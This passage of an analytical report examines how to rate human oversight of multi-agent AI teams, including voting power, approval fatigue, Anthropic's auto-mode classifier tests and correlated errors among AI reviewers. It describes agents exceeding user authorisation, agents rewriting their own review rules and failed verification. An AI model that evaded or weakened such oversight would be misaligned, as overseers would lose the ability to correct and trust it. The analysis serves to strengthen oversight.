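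| 1 | 5 | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 50 | 1,045 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 500 | 1,495 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 5,995 | 83% |

Every row describes the same day's work by the same agents. Someone could support the claim that a human decides most of what matters just by giving each escalated action a weight of 200.

### Who sets the weights

With results this sensitive, whoever chooses the weights largely determines the weighted score. Huang and colleagues had the same difficulty. They expected each program to weight the scores according to what was critical to it, but they had no guidelines for doing so. Until someone wrote them, they allowed only weights of 0 and 1, which either exclude an item or count it in full.

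Giving every action a weight of either 1 or 0 is crude, but it leaves less room for manipulation. Suppose that only 50 of the 1,000 actions could do serious harm, and that these include all 5 of the escalated ones. If those 50 get a weight of 1 and the rest get 0, human reach is 10%. The company and its critics could still argue over which actions belong among the 50, but that is easier to settle than whether deleting a customer's records is 80 or 300 times as serious as moving a button.

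The company that runs the agents has the most obvious incentive to choose flattering weights. It may also reason in a circle, treating an action as important because a human decided it. Suppose the agents approved one of the other 995 actions among themselves, and it changed how the payroll software calculates tax. If that action deserves a weight of 1,000, human reach falls from 33% to 20%, but an assessor who assumed that everything important gets escalated would never look for it.

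Letting the agents set the weights would be even worse. The release agent already judges which cases need a human decision. If its judgement of the stakes also determined the weights, a case it wrongly judged minor would go through without a human decision and then hardly count against the score.

The weights should therefore depend on the type of action, and someone other than the operator should set them before the work begins. The customer is a reasonable choice when it would bear most of the harm. A regulator would be better if the harm falls on other people, since a mistake in a canteen menu may look trivial to the customer's managers but be dangerous for an employee with a nut allergy. Zheng and colleagues' questions about harm, reversibility and accountability would serve as a basis for the weights.

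The weights are still subjective, so the assessor should always report both the weights and the unweighted figure. A reader who disagrees with the weights can then redo the sum.

### Three collectives compared

The profile is most useful for groups that would get the same rating on a single scale. The table compares the ten agents with the unreviewed swarm and with a version of the ten in which the coders maintain the reviewers' instructions. It assumes that the reviewers can block a change but rely partly on tests that the coders wrote, and that the human in each case learns about most changes from a daily report.

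| | The ten agents | Unreviewed swarm | Ten agents that rewrite their review rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reach by count | 0.5% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Human reach by stakes | 33% | 0% | 33% |
| Power and time to stop | Immediate off-switch; up to a day before the human knows | Same | Same |
| Coverage of internal review | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Reviewer independence | Moderate | No reviewers | Low |
| Who can change the goal | Human | Human | Human |
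| Who can change the membership | Company | Company | Company |
| Who can change the review rules | Company | Company, though there are none yet | The agents |
| Level on Feng and colleagues' scale | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Feng and colleagues' scale puts the first and third collectives at the same level because the human's role is the same in both. The profile separates them in the rows for reviewer independence and review rules. It would also separate the swarm from the ten agents without escalation, although both are at Level 5. Human reach would be 0% for both, but internal review coverage would be 100% for the ten agents and 0% for the swarm.

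The row for review rules also helps show how long the other scores will stay accurate. If the agents can rewrite the escalation rules, the release agent could stop escalating tomorrow, and human reach would drop from 33% to zero. The reviewers could also decide to check only one change in ten. Huang and colleagues noted a similar problem with robots, whose actual level may vary during a mission while the published level stays the same. The company would need to write a new profile for the third collective whenever its agents change a rule.

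The profile doesn't determine whether the third collective is better or worse than the swarm. The third collective has more human involvement and far more review today, but the company can add a review rule to the swarm and expect it to stay in place. A manager might well prefer the third collective if she needs ten agents for an afternoon, but might not if she needs them for five years. Goodrich and colleagues' definition likewise doesn't rank two robots when each can succeed where the other fails.

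### One threshold from several scores

Critics can object that a profile doesn't help people who have to make a decision. A law must specify which systems it applies to, and a purchasing department must accept or reject a bid. Both seem to need one number and one threshold, such as "no system above Level 3".

A yes-or-no decision doesn't require a single number, however. In many countries a learner driver has to pass a theory test and a practical one, and a brilliant score in the first does not make up for failing the second. A company buying agents to maintain its payroll software could likewise set several conditions:

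- a person decides every change to how the software calculates pay;
- another agent reviews every other change before release;
- a person can halt releases and restore the previous version within an hour of a fault appearing;
- no agent can alter the review rules.

A bid fails unless it meets all four conditions. The swarm fails at least the second, and the collective that rewrites its review rules fails the fourth, however well it does on the rest. The original ten agents would probably fail the third, because their human may not hear of a fault until the next day's report. Their operator would know what to fix, but would not if told only that the system was rejected for being at Level 4.

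Huang and colleagues support setting requirements in this way. They propose that risk rises with the gap, on any of the three axes, between what a mission requires and what the robot has. They also suggest using the summary scores for stating requirements and for communication, and the detailed measurements beneath them for building and testing. A regulator could similarly publish a short list of conditions and leave the measurements to technical standards.

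If a form has room for only one grade, the assessor could use the lowest score in the profile. That would at least keep a group from appearing well overseen when its reviewers have full coverage but are not independent. But to find the lowest score, somebody would first have to put percentages, response times and permissions on a common scale, which would raise the problem of weights again. The grade would also not show which score was the lowest.

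Profiles have drawbacks. Händler's method produces 24 scores for every system, which is too many for most buyers to take in. After four years of ALFUS workshops, Huang and colleagues still listed the scales for some measurements as "to be defined". A single level is quick to assign and easy to remember, and it may be good enough when one person supervises one agent and the only thing that varies is how often that person steps in.

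A profile also leaves some choices to the buyer. If two collectives both meet the payroll department's conditions, and one has more human reach while the other has more independent reviewers, the department has to decide which it cares about more. With a single level, the rating's designers would already have made that choice when they decided what to count.

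## Whether a human member counts as human oversight

In the ten-agent collective, the agents do all the work and the only human is outside the group. A hybrid team has at least one human among its working members. If an engineer on such a team stops a bad change, it is unclear whether this counts as human oversight of the agents or as the team correcting itself.

The two arguments for counting only human oversight lead to different answers when the human is a member of the group. The AI Act's wording concerns independence from human involvement, so the engineer's oversight would lower the rating whether or not she belongs to the group. Under the philosophical argument, a veto by any member is the group reconsidering its own decision, so her veto, like an AI member's, would not lower the rating.

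The legal wording gives the better result here because a company uses the rating to decide how much human oversight to provide, and an engineer who can really stop a change already provides some. But the company should apply that wording by looking at what she can decide, especially when the agents disagree with her, rather than by counting the humans in the group. In a team of one engineer and four agents, a fifth of the members are human whether she approves every release or just replaces broken cables when an agent tells her to.

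### Four places in the same team

Suppose an engineer and four AI agents (a planner, two coders and a release agent) maintain a hospital's appointment software. She could hold a veto, have one vote among five, give specialist advice when the agents ask, or carry out tasks they assign.

If the human member has a veto, human reach depends largely on what happens when she says nothing. If every change waits for her approval, she decides all of them and human reach is 100%. If changes go live after an hour unless she objects, and she examines 50 out of 1,000 changes, human reach is 5%. She could have stopped the other 950, but only if she had known something was wrong with them.

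A specialist whom the agents consult has a role similar to the consultant at Level 3 of Feng and colleagues' scale, but with less authority. At that level, the user gives the agent its task and can pause it or ask it to redo earlier work. Here the agents decide when to ask the specialist, what to tell her and whether to follow her answer. If a coding agent asks her whether a change would expose patients' records and is free to ignore a "yes", she has supplied information but not oversight. A rule that the coding agents must ask her about such changes and obey her answer would give her a veto over those changes.

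Agents can also give people work. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists several reasons for an agent to turn to a person, including missing information, approval of an irreversible action, physical work, and a judgement that someone must take responsibility for. It calls all of these escalation, but they give the person very different amounts of authority. A person asked to approve an irreversible action can prevent it by refusing, while a person asked to photograph a shop front has no say in what the agent does with the photograph.

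A market for such work already exists. On RentAHuman, an agent can search for people, post a paid task, accept an applicant, check evidence that the work is done, and release payment. According to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), the site launched in February 2026 and reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks. A worker who objects to a task can turn it down, but with that many workers registered, the agent can probably find someone else.

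A person can make a team much more productive without controlling any of it. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) describes an experiment on data analysis tasks that an agent called Manus had failed. Dividing the steps between a human and the agent, according to what each did well, got the tasks done accurately and improved efficiency by 68.7%. This is a good reason to use people as workers, but it is evidence about productivity rather than control.

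The table shows how each approach would treat the engineer under Feng and colleagues' levels if no other human made any decisions. For the second approach, the table counts anyone who approves an agent's work as a supervisor, not just the agent's user.

| Engineer's place | Count only human oversight | Rate each agent against its supervisor | Count AI review as oversight | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
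| Must approve every change | Level 4 | Agents at Level 4 relative to her | Level 4 if she catches enough faults | Human reach of 100% |
| One vote in five | Level 4 or 5, depending on how often her vote settles the matter | No single supervisor; each agent answers to the other voters | Level 4 if the voters together catch enough faults | Human reach equal to the share of votes she settles |
| Specialist on request | Level 5 unless her advice is binding | She is not a supervisor, because the agents make requests of her | Depends on how many faults her advice stops | Human reach of 0% unless her advice is binding |
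| Worker | Level 5 | She has a supervisor but is not one | Depends on the agents' own review | Human reach of 0% |

The third approach treats the human member like an equally accurate agent with the same powers. The vote is the hardest case for the other approaches, because she takes part in every decision but may rarely affect the outcome.

### One vote against four

Suppose the team makes a change if at least three of its five members vote for it. The engineer's vote changes the outcome only when the four agents split two to two. The agents can vote in 2⁴ = 16 ways, and 6 of those are two-to-two splits. If each agent votes independently and is equally likely to vote either way, the engineer's vote decides the outcome in 6/16, or 37.5%, of cases.

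The Banzhaf measure of voting power is the probability that a member's vote is decisive when every combination of the other members' votes is equally likely. It depends only on the voting rules, not on how the members tend to vote.

Suppose the agents vote as a block 80% of the time and independently otherwise. The block decides the outcome however the engineer votes, so her vote is decisive in only 20% × 37.5% = 7.5% of cases. Over 1,000 decisions, a log would record that a human took part in every one, but her vote would have decided only about 75.

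Kaniovski (2007), in *The Exact Bias of the Banzhaf Measure of Power*, calculated how far the measure goes wrong when its assumptions fail. In his model, one member votes independently while the others' votes are correlated, which fits the engineer and her four agents. If each agent approves half of all changes and every pair of agents has the same correlation *c*, his formula gives her a decisive vote with probability 0.375 − 0.75*c*, for values of *c* from 0 to 0.5. A fairly modest correlation of 0.2 therefore reduces her share from 37.5% to 22.5%. (The formula doesn't cover the 80% block, which is a different pattern of dependence.)

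Kaniovski expects members' votes to be correlated in most real groups, because members share information and standards. Correlation seems even more likely among agents that run on the same model and read the same files. They may also follow one another. *Who Does What?* (2026), a review of the roles people give language models in decisions, cites evidence that agents tend to side with the larger group or with more intelligent agents.

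The engineer can lose influence even if the agents vote independently. If each of the four agents approves 90% of changes, the probability of a two-to-two split is 6 × 0.9² × 0.1², or 4.9%, which is lower than with the block.

The team can protect her from this by keeping the same vote but giving her a veto over any change. The changes she might need to stop are those that two or more agents support, since they will pass if she supports them too.

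| | Agents vote independently | Agents vote as a block 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Her vote settles the outcome | 37.5% | 7.5% |
| Her vote and veto settle the outcome | 68.75% | 53.75% |
| Changes with enough agent support that her vote alone could stop | 55% | 14% |
| Changes with enough agent support that her veto could stop | 100% | 100% |

Both columns assume that an agent is as likely to vote yes as no. The second row is below 100% because the agents reject some changes by themselves, which leaves her nothing to stop. Those cases lower her score on the Banzhaf measure, so it understates how much oversight a veto provides, and the last row is a better guide.

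A veto doesn't let her make the team do anything. If all four agents vote against repairing a security hole, she can't force the repair with her vote or her veto. She would need authority over the team's goals to do that.

She might also have influence that no voting rule captures. In the slides *Voting power as a probability when votes are not independent*, Kaniovski excludes authority that someone exercises by means other than voting, but adds that it can indirectly raise or lower voting power. For instance, if the engineer can switch the team off and the agents take that into account, she may get her way more often than one would expect from the 7.5% figure.

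### Deferring to agents that agree

The calculations assume that the engineer votes according to her own judgement. If she changes her mind because four agents disagree with her, she may rarely use a veto even if she has one.

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 348 participants had the final say on predictions such as whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. They read a profile and made an initial prediction, then saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers and gave a final answer. Each adviser was right on exactly 70% of the test cases. Participants were more accurate with a small panel than with one adviser, but larger panels did not improve accuracy further. Participants relied too much on the advisers when they all agreed. A single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused participants.

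The advisers were simple statistical models, and a language model put their reasons into words. The participants were not experts in the tasks. A hospital's engineer should know more about her software than a crowdworker knows about reoffending. But she may also have less time, and four agents that share a mistake will agree with one another just as much as four that are right.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) recounts Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments on conformity, in which participants accepted an obviously false majority answer in about 32% of the critical trials. With one ally, the figure fell to about 5.5%. It also describes a 1990 version in which public conformity was 58% when the majority belonged to the participant's own social group but 8% when it did not. An engineer who regards the agents as outsiders might therefore resist them more easily than she would four human colleagues.

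Experiments on whether people conform to robots have had mixed results. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) reports that Brandstetter and colleagues found no significant conformity when robots merely stated opinions, while Salomons and colleagues did find it with a different procedure. Vollmer and colleagues found that children conformed to a group of robots but adults tended to resist. Language-model agents can also argue for their answers, so adults may not resist them as they did those robots.

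More recently, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, studied groups of 24 in which language-model agents took part as ordinary members. The share of agents ranged from 0 to 75%. Everyone in a group described the same abstract shape over 40 rounds. In each round, members worked in random pairs, then saw their partner's description and a score for how similar the two descriptions were.

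| Share of agents | Similarity of the group's final descriptions | Which members moved more towards the others |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 8.0% higher than in all-human groups | Agents, though with only three agents the difference was not significant |
| 33.3% | 23.1% lower | Humans |
| 50% | 14.5% lower | Humans |
| 75% | About as high as with 12.5% agents | Humans |

The groups with 12.5% and 75% agents reached similar levels of agreement, but on different kinds of description. People in groups with few agents settled on descriptions such as a sitting rabbit, while groups with many agents listed triangles and squares. Chen and colleagues explain that the agents' descriptions were alike before anyone had interacted, because the agents had the same training, and that the agents then changed less than the humans did.

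People also said they were less willing to adopt a description from a partner they took to be an AI, except in the groups with 75% agents, where they said they were more willing. Yet participants in those groups agreed less with the final description than participants in the groups with few agents. They had gone along with it even though nobody had outvoted them or told them what to do.

This result is a warning for the engineer, whose team is 80% agents, but it doesn't predict what will happen there, because the groups with 75% agents had only six humans each, all the agents came from one family of models, and nobody had expert knowledge of the shape. In groups with 33.3% agents, telling the agents to stick to their own descriptions gave them more influence over the ideas the group settled on. A company could therefore weaken its engineer's influence by rewording a prompt, without changing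 anyone's formal authority.

The hospital could protect her judgement by having her decide before she sees the agents' decisions. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) describes a procedure in which a human and a machine decide independently. If they agree, their decision is final, and if they disagree, a second human breaks the tie. At least one human therefore approves every final decision. Compared with a majority vote among humans, the procedure was up to 10 percentage points more accurate and needed 28% to 44% fewer human choices. It works best when the machine is about as good as the humans or better, and it needs a second person, which the hospital may not have.

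### How many agents one person can supervise

An engineer can use her own judgement only on work she has time to understand. Tomašev and colleagues write that the number of agents a person can supervise depends on the task, how serious mistakes are, and how reliable the agents and the supervisor are. *OrchVis* (2025) cites earlier work by Kolling and colleagues showing that the effort of directly coordinating agents grows at least in proportion to their number.

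Software developers have started to find out how many agents one person can oversee. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly run several coding agents at once. Most used two to four agents, and eight said they usually used three. One described sending small, isolated problems to 20 agents in the cloud. All 14 found that coordinating and monitoring agents took effort. They overlooked agents that were waiting for an answer, and one developer forgot what they had told the first agent by the time they got back to it.

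Long and colleagues then built a tool that plans the work, keeps a log for each agent, and shows which agents need attention. Sixteen developers each worked on two projects, one with the tool and one without, and had 20 minutes to complete six tasks in each.

| Average result | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
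| Agents they would be comfortable supervising in future | 2.56 | 4.00 |

The developers got more done with more agents, but they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting them. For an autonomy rating, control and the ability to redirect agents matter more than the extra tasks. Nobody in the study had to review code or merge changes, so three or four agents is probably too many for someone who has to approve everything the agents write.

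The size of the tasks matters too. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) studied 17 developers, 12 of them from one company, who mostly gave agents fairly small tasks. The developers could often check the work afterwards instead of monitoring it live. Someone supervising agents through weeks of connected work would have far more to keep track of.

If one person can follow three or four agents, a company would need three or four people to supervise the ten software agents directly. *OrchVis* recommends putting an orchestrator, an agent that directs the others and summarises their work, between them and the human. The human then leads at a strategic level instead of acting as one more agent in the group. This reduces the human's work, but the human now depends on the orchestrator to report the right things. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that keeping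 a human in the loop is meaningful only if that person can independently see what is happening in it. An engineer who uses an orchestrator should therefore be able to inspect any agent's work directly, and should sometimes do so even when the summary gives her no reason to.

### Supervising some agents and taking orders from others

An engineer can approve the work of two coders and still get her tasks from the planner. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent can be a user and have a user at the same time, and so can a person. Tomašev and colleagues also allow for mutual delegation, in which group members assign work to each other.

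Suppose the coders make 120 changes a day, and each needs the engineer's approval. If she does nothing else in an eight-hour day, she has four minutes for each change. If the planner also gives her six hours of repairs, she has one minute. She still has her veto, and the planner has not overruled her, but she has lost three-quarters of the time she needs to use it well. The planner might assign the repairs because they are urgent, not to avoid scrutiny.

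Taking orders may also make her less inclined to object. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of a "zone of indifference" from research on organisations. It is the range of instructions that people carry out without thinking critically about them, because they accept the authority giving them. An engineer who follows the planner's instructions all morning could easily approve a change in the afternoon because the planner has marked it urgent.

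Companies already let software manage people. Tomašev and colleagues describe ride-hailing systems that assign work, set performance targets and enforce rules of behaviour, and they cite research linking such systems to stress and worse jobs. A driver controls the car, but the software has a lot of control over where the car goes, so it would be a mistake to count the driver as a human overseer of that software.

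In a graph of who supervises whom, arrows run from the planner, which is an agent, to the human engineer, and from her to the coders. An assessor who traced the arrows back from a coder and stopped at the engineer would miss the planner's power over her.

Robotics researchers have long divided authority more finely than this. Goodrich and colleagues explain that Thomas Sheridan's levels of automation specify who is responsible for starting, interrupting and ending a machine's behaviour. They also describe "social contract" algorithms, which let a human, a robot or both reassign these responsibilities. On the hospital team, the planner starts the engineer's tasks, and the engineer can stop the coders' changes. The assessor also needs to know who can change that arrangement. If the planner can hand the approvals to a reviewer agent whenever the engineer falls behind, she keeps her authority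 only as long as the planner allows.

One rating can cover the team if the engineer's authority extends to all its consequential actions and no agent can overrule her, replace her or use up the time she needs for oversight. Otherwise, a single level will misdescribe part of the work. Suppose she approves 120 consequential actions a day by the coders, while the planner and the release agent take another 80 that no human approves. Human reach is then 120 out of 200, or 60%. The coders are at Level 4 relative to the engineer, and the other two agents are at Level 5. Level 4 would be wrong for the 80 actions that no human approves, Level 5 would be wrong for the 120 that she approves, and the average weighted by actions, (120 × 4 + 80 × 5) / 200 = 4.4, would describe neither group.

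If a form allows only one level, the assessor should choose Level 5 whenever any of those 80 actions could do serious harm, because the engineer has no authority over them. The hospital could justify a lower rating by requiring her approval for the harmful ones as well, reserving review hours that the planner can't fill, and making changes wait when she runs out of time.

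## How well agents check one another compared with human approvers

Requiring an engineer's approval for every harmful action protects a hospital only if she recognises which actions are harmful. Similarly, on the functional view, AI reviewers lower a collective's autonomy rating only if they reliably catch errors. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared people with an AI checker on the same dangerous commands, and the checker caught far more. But other research suggests that a group of AI reviewers is less reliable than its size implies.

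### How auto mode works

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. It originally asked the user for permission before each action. In auto mode, another model makes most of these approvals. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

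Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains which actions a second model checks. Reading and searching files skip the check because they can't change anything, as do edits to files inside the project, because the user can review them later. Most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and launching further agents, go to the second model, a classifier that allows or blocks each one.

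The classifier has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons before deciding. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But the second stage also lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user authorised, and the share the classifier missed rose from 6.6% with one stage to 17% with both. With so few cases, the true miss rate for both stages could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

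The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't argue the classifier into a bad decision. Restoring both made the classifier worse at spotting actions that went too far. So the classifier does fairly well on one test of independence, which is whether a reviewer sees evidence that the worker did not select.

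When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user.

### The same commands, two approvers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares human approvers with the classifier on the same clearly dangerous commands. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew it was an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through the session, each tester saw one permission prompt that showed a dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

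| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Anthropic reports the figures 143, 937, 800 and 6, and the other numbers follow by subtraction. The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier stopped 89%. If a tester had also checked every command the classifier allowed, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%.

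The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. This is approval fatigue, in which people receive so many requests that they stop paying attention to what they approve.

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use, and suspects that many do so by reflex. This figure is harder to interpret, because most commands are harmless and a careful person would also approve nearly all of them. For many users, though, the realistic alternative to AI review is no review, since 62% have either switched off permission checks or told Claude to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

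Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was serious enough to affect live systems, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and some keep manual approval for their riskiest work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the technology company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each action himself when working on live infrastructure. In such sessions, the agent has more chances to do serious damage, however carefully the engineer reads the prompts. For this reason, and because a model graded the harm, the controlled test is much better evidence.

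### What a test of single commands leaves open

Anthropic sells the product, commissioned the study, and published the result while announcing that auto mode would become the default. It has not said how it chose the dangerous commands. If they resembled the actions in the classifier's block rules, the test would have favoured the classifier. The testers also worked in a practice environment, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer whose own system was at risk.

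The comparison also omits false alarms, so a checker that blocked every command would have scored perfectly by stopping all 1,053 dangerous ones. The 0.4% figure suggests that the classifier did not succeed this way, although it comes from different data and perhaps from an earlier version of the classifier.

The 89% might not hold for less obvious dangers either. In most of the misses Anthropic examined in earlier tests, the classifier correctly identified an action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For example, a user might ask Claude to "clean up" some work without meaning that it could overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reads every prompt, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. The study shows that the classifier beats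 a typical approver, which is easier than beating an attentive one.

People may pay more attention when asked to approve something larger than a command. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of single permission requests. Many of the plan rejections may reflect taste or a change of mind, so the difference doesn't prove that users are good at reviewing plans. Still, someone who approves commands by reflex may not do the same with plans.

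A test that swaps in one dangerous command can't show which approvers, human or AI, would notice a mistake in the plan. Suppose the human in charge of the ten software agents asks them to archive inactive accounts, and the planner decides that anyone who hasn't logged in for a month is inactive. The coders write clean code that passes its tests, and each command is routine. Every approver could judge every command correctly, and thousands of customers would still lose access.

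The test also doesn't measure code review, which is most of what the ten agents' reviewers do. Auto mode lets Claude edit files inside a project without a classifier check, so a coder could introduce a serious bug that the classifier never examines.

### Models that make the same mistakes

An AI reviewer that is accurate on average can still be a poor check on a particular coder if it makes the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice tests. Among the questions that both models got wrong, they counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer.

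| Data set | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Replacing both a coding agent and its reviewer with better models may therefore reduce errors overall, but the reviewer may miss a larger share of those that remain.

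A model acting as a judge will mark another model's wrong answer as correct if it would give the same answer itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider, and underrated models that were more accurate. So a weak reviewer could reject a strong coder's good work as well as approve bad work.

AI judges also give higher marks to models that resemble them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judge models mark 39 models' written answers to up to 8,707 hard questions, without an answer key. They measured how similar each judge was to each model by comparing their mistakes on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Models more similar to the judge received higher marks, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' accuracy. One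 judge, a large Qwen model, passed 71% of a small Qwen model's answers but only 67% of a more accurate Llama model's.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. This evidence is correlational and comes from multiple-choice questions and models that are now old, but it agrees with Kim and colleagues' result. The finding matters because companies are likely to rely most on AI reviewers when models have become too capable for people to check easily.

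Models can be particularly lenient about their own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), GPT-5 and a Claude model both rated GPT-5's solutions to coding problems. GPT-5's ratings were inflated mainly for the wrong solutions, and giving models more room to reason did not remove the bias. OpenAI's coding agents review their own changes before asking other agents to review them. On this evidence, self-review is useful for catching slips but shouldn't count for much as oversight.

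### Nine reviewers worth two

If reviewers make the same mistakes, adding more of them helps less than one would expect. A formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent reviewers a panel is worth. For *k* reviewers whose errors have an average correlation of *r*:

effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The panel is worth its full size when the reviewers' errors are unrelated (*r* = 0), and only one reviewer when they always make the same errors (*r* = 1).

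Kohli (2026) applied this to nine models from seven families in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. In the main test, the models judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

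Other studies found similar shortfalls. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of models to check product labels for online shops, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested panels that choose between two AI responses.

| Study | Judges | Average correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | About 0.2 | 3.5 |

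Test results differ on whether a panel of judges is better than the best single judge. In Kohli's tests, the best single judge roughly matched or beat the whole panel, but in *SynthAVE* the panel beat every individual judge. A company usually doesn't know in advance which judge is best, so a panel may be a sensible choice even if it is only as useful as two or three reviewers.

Studies also disagree on how much it helps to use models from different companies. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within the same model family and 0.34 across families. Kohli found a difference of only about 0.05, and the two judges with the most similar errors were a Claude model and a Gemini model, which come from different companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that changing the model family, the prompt or the training seed doesn't eliminate shared errors.

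People share errors too. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would be worth between four and six independent judges on the same sentences. That is about twice the figure for the models, but the comparison favours people because the majority view of 100 people defined the right answer. On a different task whose right answers were fixed in advance, the nine models were still worth only two independent judges. Kohli also warns that the correlations may differ for code review.

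The cost of shared errors is easiest to see with two reviewers. Suppose the ten agents produce 100 faulty changes a day, both reviewers examine every change, and each reviewer misses 10% of the faults. If *p* is the share that each misses and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is:

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

The first term is what two independent reviewers would both miss, and the second is the extra overlap that comes from the correlation.

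| Correlation between misses | Faults both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.39 | 4.5% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

If the two reviewers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, five or six faulty changes a day reach customers instead of one, even though each reviewer is just as accurate. An assessor who tested the reviewers separately would find that each catches 90% of faults and might wrongly conclude that together they catch 99%.

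A human approver's mistakes can be correlated with an AI reviewer's. In Anthropic's test, people approved 86% of all dangerous commands but 95% of those that the classifier had missed (110 out of 116). The numbers are small, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Some commands were probably hard for anyone to recognise as dangerous.

The company could reduce the overlap by giving the reviewers different evidence as well as different models. One reviewer might read the code while the other runs the software and compares the results with records the coders can't edit. If both only read the coders' summary, they could easily miss the same fault, even if different companies built them.

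### When the checking itself fails

Most of this research tests judges on isolated questions. In a working group of agents, a review can also fail because no agent carries it out properly or acts on it. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues studied seven systems on more than 200 tasks and sorted their failures into 14 types. A little under a quarter of the failures involved verification, for example when a system stopped without a proper check or approved a wrong result. Many checks were superficial, and adding one that compared the result with the overall goal improved performance.

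The models in that study date from 2023 to 2025, but newer models have the same problem. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to agents that carry out investigations and counted how many runs included an incorrect verification.

| Model | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

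Part of this gap is to be expected, since a run that ends with a wrong answer will often include an agent approving it. More surprisingly, with two of the three models, agents also wrongly verified something in about half of the successful runs, so a good final result is weak evidence that the checking worked.

Discussion between agents can make their answers worse. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies the communication failures that occur when agents deliberate over several rounds and still reach a wrong answer. Its recommendations include checking evidence and preserving disagreement. Because it covers only failed runs, it can't show how often discussion helps. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives two examples from agents that estimated probabilities for prediction markets. In one, peer criticism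 suppressed a correct minority view. In the other, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

An assessor who asked only whether another agent was involved would count both examples as full coverage. It would be better for each reviewer to record a verdict before seeing anyone else's, much as the hospital's engineer should decide before seeing the agents' votes.

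*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that work for different people and hold private information. It adds a type of failure called "detection without consequence", in which an agent notices a problem but nothing happens as a result. A reviewer like that might score well on a test of how many faults it spots, but on the functional view it provides no oversight, because the error still goes through.

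### The July 2026 incident

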